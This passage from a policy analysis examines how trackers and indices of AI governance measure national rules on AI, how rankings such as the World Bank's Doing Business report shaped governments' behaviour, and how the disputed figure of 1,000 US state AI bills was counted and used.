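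In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made voluntary commitments to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). A tracker of binding law would rightly exclude the accord. Schwab and colleagues would also exclude it, because they omit voluntary industry commitments. But the accord names the developers it covers, unlike most binding provisions in their dataset.

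### Whether general measures still help

On this evidence, the usual labels and scores may reveal almost nothing about catastrophic risk. The labels "horizontal" and "risk-based" don't show whether a country has binding duties for model developers. Several sources call the United States "vertical" even though its government forced a company to withdraw frontier models and California has a law aimed at frontier developers in every sector.

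General rankings are little better as a guide to a country's rules in the one sample that allows a comparison. To check that their sample was varied, Schwab and colleagues scored the jurisdictions on economic weight, defence, computing resources, diplomacy, democracy and participation in AI governance. France came first but has no domestic hard law on general-purpose AI. Japan came third and has 25 provisions, none of them binding. Brazil came twelfth and has 18 binding ones. A high rank did not guarantee strong rules, though the ranking was not an index of AI governance and the researchers did not calculate a correlation.

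Defenders of the general indices can reply that state capacity may matter more than AI rules in a crisis. If an AI system helped someone attack a power grid, a government would need competent regulators, working courts and officials who could coordinate quickly. The June withdrawal supports this argument because the Commerce Department used powers that did not depend on an AI statute. The financial documents in Schwab and colleagues' dataset also support it. Four of the five, all of them soft law, contain 15 of the 55 recommendations that a regulator could enforce, because banks already answer to the supervisors who wrote them.

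Powers created for other purposes have limits, however. Existing reporting duties, such as a bank's duty to report fraud, may not cover an AI failure that causes no suspicious transaction, data breach or service outage. Authority over a developer also depends on where it is based, and the United States could act against Anthropic because the company is American. An equally capable government elsewhere could restrict a foreign model in its own market but could not easily make the developer change it.

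The indices also measure capacity by things like national AI strategies and the number of internet users, which are at best indirect evidence that officials could respond to an emergency. Adams and colleagues looked at how governments carry out their frameworks, and their counts come closer to measuring a government's ability to intervene than a total score does. They found that 70 countries had run training courses or workshops, but only 28 had independent oversight bodies and 22 had systems for monitoring and evaluation.

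A second reply is that most countries host no frontier developer, so marking them down for having no rules on training would be unfair. In the foreword to GIRAI, Robert Opp of the United Nations Development Programme argues that most governments deal with AI mainly as adopters. Their most important decisions concern procurement, public services and redress. Schwab and colleagues likewise suggest that rules on the use of AI may be a deliberate choice rather than a failed attempt to regulate models. They cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that countries without a frontier developer can achieve more by governing deployment.

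This is a good defence of GIRAI's choice of subject, and it suggests that the checklist should vary by country. For Peru, an incident-reporting channel or a sound procurement rule may be more useful than a compute threshold that no local company would reach. But a jurisdiction can regulate developers it doesn't host. The EU hosts none that meet California's threshold, yet its rules bind foreign developers that offer models in its large market.

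It is disputed how much the EU's rules protect people in other countries. Schwab and colleagues describe one view, that developers can sell the same model everywhere and supply more paperwork in Europe, which would leave people elsewhere no safer. The opposing view is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that developers that signed the code will find it cheaper to keep one version for the world. If the second view is right, a country could benefit from strong frontier rules that trackers don't list under that country.

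### A framework that scores what policies provide

Prabhakar and colleagues propose a method that would record more of the checklist than any existing index does. An evaluator scores a country's portfolio of official instruments on 25 criteria in five categories: risk governance and safety, feasibility, scope, individual rights, and socioeconomic impact.

The safety category covers whether a policy requires testing, whether reviewers are independent, and whether a responsible person can pause, restrict or retire a system. One item concerns advanced or general-purpose systems. A country can earn credit on it without using words such as "frontier" if its rules cover the relevant systems and risks. A strategy document would therefore not earn credit merely for using the right vocabulary.

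Each item under a criterion receives a score from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means that a defined search found no provision, 2 means that the policy mentions the issue without a specific commitment, and 5 means that it sets out the actors and procedures in detail. Legal force is a separate item. The EU AI Act and South Korea's Act would each score 5 on it, and Singapore's voluntary framework would score 2, even though Singapore's text may describe a practice more clearly than a statute does.

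An evaluator who can't establish whether a provision exists marks the item "not scorable" and leaves it out of the average. If a country scores 4, 4, 2 and 2 on four of the five safety criteria and the fifth is not scorable, its safety average is 3.0. Treating the unknown provision as absent would lower the average to 2.6, which would penalise the country for publishing little or writing in a language the evaluator can't read. The evaluator must also report how much of the rubric was scorable, so that readers can see when a good average leaves out a large part of it.

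The overall score would still be a poor guide to frontier risk because, by default, it gives equal weight to the five categories, to the criteria within each category and to the items within each criterion. A country that scored 1 on safety and 4 on everything else would receive 3.4, ahead of a country that scored 3 throughout. Legal force is one of at least four items under enforceability, which is one of six criteria in its category, so it accounts for at most 0.83 per cent of the total. Replacing voluntary guidance with a statute would raise that item from 2 to 5 but add at most 0.025 points to the overall score.

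Prabhakar and colleagues recognise this problem and tell readers to begin with the category results. They allow evaluators studying advanced models to give more weight to testing and intervention if they choose the weights in advance and also publish the default result. They also acknowledge that an average treats the steps between scores as equal, although the step from 1 to 2 may not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5.

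The framework's reliability is untested. The researchers have not yet applied it to the complete policies of the eight jurisdictions they discuss, so there are no national scores to compare with those from GIRAI or the Oxford index. They want several evaluators to score the same policies independently, calculate a weighted kappa or Krippendorff's alpha before discussing their differences, and keep the original scores. Until then, they advise against treating small differences in scores as meaningful. Evaluators could easily disagree about whether a provision is "substantial" or "comprehensive", especially when several instruments jointly support one score.

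Which instruments are assessed could matter even more than how they are scored. The framework excludes laws below the national level unless the evaluator declares a different scope. An assessment of the United States under the default rule would therefore omit California's SB 53, even though that law covers the same kind of developer as the framework's safety category.

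## How rankings and counts shape what policymakers believe

A misleading score matters most when it influences officials, for example by leading a minister to conclude that the country has too few AI rules or to fund a programme mainly to raise the score. Rankings and counts could influence officials by drawing attention to a subject, putting a government's reputation at stake, serving as targets in national strategies or affecting who receives money. Officials may also take the choice of indicators as a guide to what a good AI policy should contain.

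Researchers know much more about how other rankings shape policymakers' beliefs than about how AI rankings do. The best evidence concerns the World Bank's Doing Business report, which ranked countries by how easily firms could deal with regulation.

### What the Doing Business ranking did

World Bank staff put the first Doing Business data online in 2002 and published a full ranking in 2006. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) uses several methods to test whether the ranking changed governments' behaviour.

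Between 2010 and 2017, online media mentioned the ranking more often than seven similar rankings combined. Doshi and colleagues also found 51 English-language news stories from 2016 in which senior officials from 26 countries discussed it. In half of those countries, officials publicly committed to reaching a particular rank. Indonesia's president, for example, wanted to move from 109th place to 40th. These stories show how governments that cared about the ranking discussed it, but not how many governments cared.

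If the ranking changed policy, governments should have cut red tape faster after 2006. Doshi and colleagues tested this in 134 countries by tracking the minimum capital, cost, number of procedures and number of days required to start a business. All four fell after 2006. But countries had already been cutting red tape, and once the researchers allowed for that trend, only cost and procedures still showed a break from it. The immediate drops were about 5 per cent and 2 per cent, and neither was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Doshi and colleagues call the effects modest and add that the Bank introduced its ratings gradually, which makes a sudden change hard to detect.

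By 2015, more than 50 governments had committees that used the World Bank's Doing Business data to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, these countries made 2.7 reforms a year, compared with 1.2 elsewhere. They rose 11 places in the ranking on average, while the others fell 13. Each of their reforms gained them about twice as many places as a reform elsewhere, which suggests that they chose reforms the Bank would count. But the study had no dates for when the committees began, and governments already keen on reform may be more likely to set one up.

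The cleanest test was an experiment with 150 US investment professionals. All read the same four economic facts about an unnamed emerging economy. One group read nothing else, a second also learned that the country ranked 30th in Doing Business, and a third learned that it ranked 130th. They then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to recommend investing there.

Investors who saw the rank of 30 gave ratings 1.1 points higher than those who saw 130. Investors who saw no rank gave ratings about a point higher than the 130 group and close to those of the 30 group, so the difference came mostly from the bad rank lowering ratings. This effect is less certain than Doshi and colleagues suggest. They call it significant in all four of their tests, but in the test that controls for the investors' backgrounds, the gap shrinks to 0.6 points and the p-value is 0.096. The investors also had very little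 other information, so the effect on real decisions would probably be smaller.

A second experiment, with members of the Indian public, comes closer to measuring political beliefs. All participants read that India ranked 130th, but the rank they saw for China varied. Those who read that China ranked high thought it more important to improve India's position.

The most detailed case is India, where Narendra Modi promised to raise the country from 130th place to 50th, and later to 30th, in the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking. Officials drew up 46 proposals that closely followed the Bank's indicators, and the government cut the time to register a business from 27 days to one. It also ranked India's states against each other. Doshi and colleagues think that Modi would have pursued reform anyway, but that the ranking influenced which reforms the government chose.

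Governments that care about a ranking have a reason to press its makers for a better result. Indian officials lobbied the World Bank's Doing Business team to raise their scores. In January 2018 Paul Romer, the Bank's chief economist, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the Bank had manipulated the rankings to undermine Chile's socialist government, but then retracted the claim. Sandefur and Wadhwa, in *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings*, thought the accusation probably wasn't credible but didn't trust the numbers either. The Bank later found irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions, affecting China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan, and it ended the report in September 2021.

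### AI ranks as publicity and as targets

Governments already use AI rankings for publicity, as Ukraine's digital ministry did with its 14-place climb in the Oxford index. *World Bank 2026 Report Highlights Saudi Arabia's Progress in AI Investment* (2026), from Saudi Arabia's communications ministry (MCIT), presented a place among the top ten countries for private AI investment as "international recognition" that reflected the leadership's support. Such statements are good evidence that governments value a high rank, but they don't show that any official believes the rank is accurate or that a low one would have changed a policy.

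A target in a national strategy is a stronger commitment, because others can check later whether the government met it. Saudi Arabia is again the best documented case, although sources disagree about what it promised. Levy Yeyati writes that the country launched a strategy in 2024 to rank among the top 15 countries in AI and the top 10 in an open data index. But Saudipedia's *National Strategy for Data and AI (NSDAI)* (2025) confirms that the Saudi data and AI authority, SDAIA, announced the strategy at a summit in Riyadh in 2020.

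SDAIA's *National Strategy for Data & AI*, the official narrative from October 2020, sets nine targets for 2030. Two are to rank among the top 10 countries in an open data index and among the top 20 for peer-reviewed publications on data and AI. The others include about 300 start-ups and 15,000 local specialists. Sharma's coverage of the launch, *Saudi Arabia unveils national strategy for data and AI*, also mentions an aim to place in the top 15 in AI. That aim does not appear in the official narrative, so it may come from a speech or another version of the strategy.

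As Sharma words it, the aim also doesn't specify which ranking to use. That gives the government a lot of freedom in judging whether it has met the aim, because a country's place can depend heavily on the index, as India's does.

The open data target is more precise and is backed by a policy. SDAIA planned to collect government data in standard formats and then, from 2025, publish it by default unless security or privacy prevented this. But the strategy also gives economic reasons for opening the data, such as helping start-ups, so the government might have done the same without any index. The strategy is therefore only weak evidence that ranks change what a government does, though it is strong evidence that they become official targets.

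### Money

The best documented link between an index and public money involves the Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency. Doshi and colleagues report that it uses some of the Doing Business indicators when it awards funding. A poor country that wants a grant therefore has a direct reason to improve on those indicators, whatever its officials think of them.

The evidence for AI indices is much thinner. Levy Yeyati writes that billions in budgets depend on index scores, but the examples of governments trying to raise their ranks concern strategies, ministries and recruitment. None involves a grant or loan that depended on an AI score. Development banks use the scores in research. Mandon's World Bank paper, for example, used the IMF's index to look for countries that do better than their economies would predict. An economist who uses a score this way might later advise a government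 or help design a loan, but someone would have to follow those decisions to find out whether the score affected them.

### The ideas of good policy built into the indicators

Officials may treat an index as a checklist even if they never set a target. *Global indicators and AI policy* (Erkkilä, 2023), a University of Helsinki study, examines which policies such a checklist would lead to, using seven indices. Four measure competitiveness, innovation, talent or human capital, and their makers say they are also relevant to AI. The other three are the Oxford index, the Tortoise index and an index of cities from the Oliver Wyman Forum, part of a consultancy. Erkkilä traced where each index got its data, compared the concepts behind the indicators and read the accompanying reports.

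The AI indices relied heavily on older ideas and data. Only three of the 42 indicators in the Oxford edition that Erkkilä studied were specific to AI: whether a country had an AI strategy, how many AI companies worth over a billion dollars it had, and how many AI research papers it published. The cities index had none. The Tortoise index was an exception, as its makers took 72 per cent of their data from companies and online platforms such as LinkedIn and GitHub.

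Erkkilä concludes that the indices present AI policy as a race for talent and data. They portray governments mainly as hosts for innovative firms, providing open labour markets, open data and good universities, and give little space to ethics and international regulation. In 2020, Oxford Insights tested a separate index of responsible AI use in 34 countries. The United States and the United Kingdom did poorly in it, despite being near the top of the main ranking. Oxford Insights left these results out of the main index in 2021, and had explained that many of the relevant values are hard to quantify and that global data are scarce.

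Reusing old data can also spread its faults. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* lists three other well-known indices that included Doing Business data, among them the World Economic Forum's Global Competitiveness Index. According to Erkkilä, the Oxford index drew on the Forum's index, and the cities index used the Doing Business ranking directly. An official who consulted the cities index for advice on AI therefore also got the Bank's views on deregulation.

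Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, made related criticisms in 2023, arguing that "readiness" and "capacity" are ambiguous and that index makers measure them with inconsistent proxies. A count of AI projects may give equal weight to a search engine that uses advanced language processing and a city council that runs a decades-old algorithm. Several indices rely on LinkedIn profiles, where people describe their own skills and sometimes exaggerate. Chatham House also described the Oxford index as having only ten indicators, seven of them from other indices. Erkkilä's figure is much higher, probably because Chatham House was describing an older edition or the ten groups into which Oxford Insights sorted its indicators.

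Chatham House was more broadly concerned that the idea of an AI race could lead governments to skip ethical safeguards or adopt them only to get ahead. It suggested that press freedom, the rule of law and education outside science and engineering might be better indicators of whether a state can use AI well. GIRAI has since included the rule of law among its enabling conditions. Oxford Insights has also rebuilt its index, so some of the details in both critiques are out of date.

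Erkkilä shows what someone who took an index seriously would learn from it, while Chatham House states that rising in the rankings has become official policy in many countries, without naming them. Neither critique measures what officials believe. To show that officials had learned from an index, a researcher could compare successive drafts of a national strategy with the indicators its drafters had been reading.

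### Do governments "invest for the index"?

Levy Yeyati makes the strongest claim about AI rankings, that governments "invest for the index", spending on what the indices measure instead of what their citizens need. Besides Saudi Arabia, the examples include the United Arab Emirates, which set up high-profile AI ministries and recruited foreign talent partly, Levy Yeyati argues, to rise in innovation rankings. Levy Yeyati contrasts these countries with Brazil and Chile, whose ethical and rights-based frameworks earned them little international credit.

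The examples are plausible, but they show what governments did rather than why. A government that only wanted a strong AI sector would also appoint a minister and recruit researchers. Timing also weakens one example, Levy Yeyati's claim that the EU's good results in the IMF and AGILE indices reinforced its ambition to regulate AI through the AI Act. The European Commission published the first draft of the Act in April 2021, but the IMF's scores are for 2023 and AGILE is newer still. Good results could have encouraged the EU to finish the law, but they can't explain why the Commission proposed it.

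The most specific evidence is a footnote in which Levy Yeyati reports that several Latin American governments published AI strategies, often in English, to gain visibility in indices such as Oxford's, even when they had almost no budget to carry them out. The footnote calls this evidence anecdotal, and the 2026 version from the Inter-American Development Bank says only that problems with the indices "might incentivize" such behaviour.

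Governments have an incentive to publish an AI strategy, because doing so carried a lot of weight in the 2024 Oxford index and costs much less than a research programme. But a country can gain from this only once, and the leading countries already have. If governments do invest to raise their ranking, the effect should be clearest among countries that had no strategy when the ranking began.

### A thousand state bills

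Counts from trackers can influence a debate without any ranking. In 2025 the US Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. Supporters of the moratorium, a form of federal pre-emption (national law overriding state law), warned that companies would otherwise face a patchwork of conflicting state rules. The figure of more than 1,000 state AI bills came up repeatedly in the debate. The law firm Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Out, State AI Regulation Gold Rush In* (2025) described these bills as a "legislative tsunami".

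It is unclear who first published the figure of more than 1,000 state AI bills. It counts AI-related bills that legislators had introduced, whether or not they passed and whatever they would do. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, went through the bills for *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills* and concluded that the claim didn't hold up. Adler would be surprised if more than about 40 a year mattered for the development of frontier AI.

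Winters and Weiland (2025), in *Debunking The Deregulators*, an article for the Consumer Federation of America, also dispute the figure of 1,000 bills. They note that some of the bills only create task forces or allocate money. They contrast an all-inclusive database, VAILL, with the IAPP's tracker of state legislation, which lists only generally applicable bills that cover private organisations. In July 2025 the IAPP tracker contained 56 bills, of which six had passed. They add that state legislators introduced nearly 250,000 bills of all kinds in the previous legislative year, so 1,000 would be about 0.4 per cent of the total.

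Other organisations reported figures in between. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* counted 260 measures by 27 June 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* covers 210 bills that could directly or indirectly affect how private companies develop or deploy AI. PYMNTS, a business news site, put the number of the year's bills aimed at private use of AI at about 450.

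| Bills in 2025 | Source of the count | What it covers | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 | Goodwin; Jamison and Palacios Figueroa | Any AI-related bill | About 100 |
| About 450 | PYMNTS | Bills on private use of AI | Not given |
| 260 | Brookings | AI-related measures, to 27 June | 22 |
| 210 | Future of Privacy Forum | Bills that could affect private companies' AI | 20 |
| 56 | IAPP, cited by Winters and Weiland | Generally applicable private-sector bills, to July | 6 |
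| At most about 40 | Adler | Bills that matter for frontier AI | Not given |

The figure of about 100 new laws comes from *More than 1,000 AI bills later, here's what states are actually doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026). In every row that counts both bills and laws, roughly one bill in ten passed, so a reader who mistook bills for laws would overcount laws about tenfold, whichever tracker they used.

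The smaller counts are biased too. Adler's 40 suits a frontier developer, but an insurer that uses AI to assess claims would also care about bills on insurance. The IAPP's 56 probably leaves out many bills on particular uses, such as hiring or chatbots for children. None of these counts measures how hard the laws are to follow. Supporters of pre-emption can reply that even 100 new laws in 38 states are a lot for a small company to follow, especially if the definitions conflict.

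Growth over time is a better argument for those who worry about a patchwork. Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* counted nearly 700 state AI bills in 2024. If the counting rules were similar, the increase to more than 1,000 would show that legislators' interest was growing quickly. But Brookings' other count was 260 for the first half of 2025, so the rules may differ even within one institution.

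It is also unclear whether the number changed anyone's mind. Congress dropped the moratorium even though the figure was widely used, but members had many other reasons for their votes. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa repeated the number after the vote, in February 2026, and added that most state efforts dealt with concrete problems, such as how state agencies should use AI and how to protect children. The same figure can therefore support alarm or reassurance, depending on what the writer says about the bills.

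### Useful pressure and sceptical officials

Pressure from rankings can be beneficial. In 2005, World Bank staff defended a single Doing Business rank by arguing that politicians and journalists understand it easily, which creates pressure for reform. Doshi and colleagues add that leaders can use outside criticism to overcome officials or monopolies that benefit from the existing rules. The share of countries requiring fewer than six procedures to start a business rose from 13 per cent in 2002 to half by 2014. Part of that change would have happened anyway, but entrepreneurs benefit when they can register a company in a day instead of a month.

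How useful the pressure from a ranking is depends on what the ranking measures. Doshi and colleagues cite research that compared Doing Business ranks, which were based on formal law, with what firms experienced. The two were largely unrelated, and some firms in low-ranked countries got construction permits faster than firms in higher-ranked ones. Unions objected that the ranking ignored the effects of deregulation on workers. AI indices raise the same issue. A government that creates an independent oversight body just to improve its GIRAI score still gives citizens somewhere to complain, but one that publishes a strategy without a budget gives them very little.

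Officials may also discount AI rankings, and they have better reasons to than they had with Doing Business. Doing Business received about two-thirds of the media mentions in its field, so a government couldn't easily point to a rival ranking that placed it higher. AI has several prominent rankings that often disagree, so a ministry can publicise the one that places its country highest and ignore the rest. Many of their components, such as research output or national income, also change too slowly for a minister to raise them before the next edition. Both differences suggest that AI rankings put less pressure on governments than Doing Business did, though no one has tested this directly.

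### Measuring the effect on beliefs

Researchers could adapt the investor experiment by giving technology policy officials the same short description of an unnamed country's AI laws. Some officials would also see a high rank, some a low rank, some two conflicting rankings, and some no rank. They would then estimate how well the country protects people from harmful AI and say which policy they would fund next. If their estimates followed the rank, the rank would have changed their beliefs, because the laws were identical. Asking again a month later would show whether the effect lasted.

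The study would need more people than the investor experiment, which had about 50 investors in each group and could detect a gap of a full point on the seven-point scale. Judging by how much the investors' answers varied, detecting a gap of half a point would take about 170 people per group, or nearly 700 for four groups. That many officials would be hard to recruit, so the researchers might have to work through civil service training courses. Volunteers might also be more interested in AI, and better informed about the rankings, than most officials.

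The same method would work for the state bills. Researchers could tell some legislative staff that states introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, tell others that states enacted about 100 laws, and give a third group both figures and explain what each covers. They could then ask everyone how many state AI rules a typical AI company must follow and whether Congress should override them. The answers would show whether staff mistake bills for laws and whether that mistake affects their view of pre-emption.

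Errors in Oxford Insights' 2025 index also created a natural experiment. For a few weeks before the correction, some governments saw a rank that was too high and others saw one that was too low, for reasons unrelated to their policies. Researchers could compare what ministries and legislators in the two groups said about AI policy during that time. The known errors shifted ranks by only a few places, and the period was too short for a government to change a law, so the comparison could reveal effects on public statements but probably not on policy.
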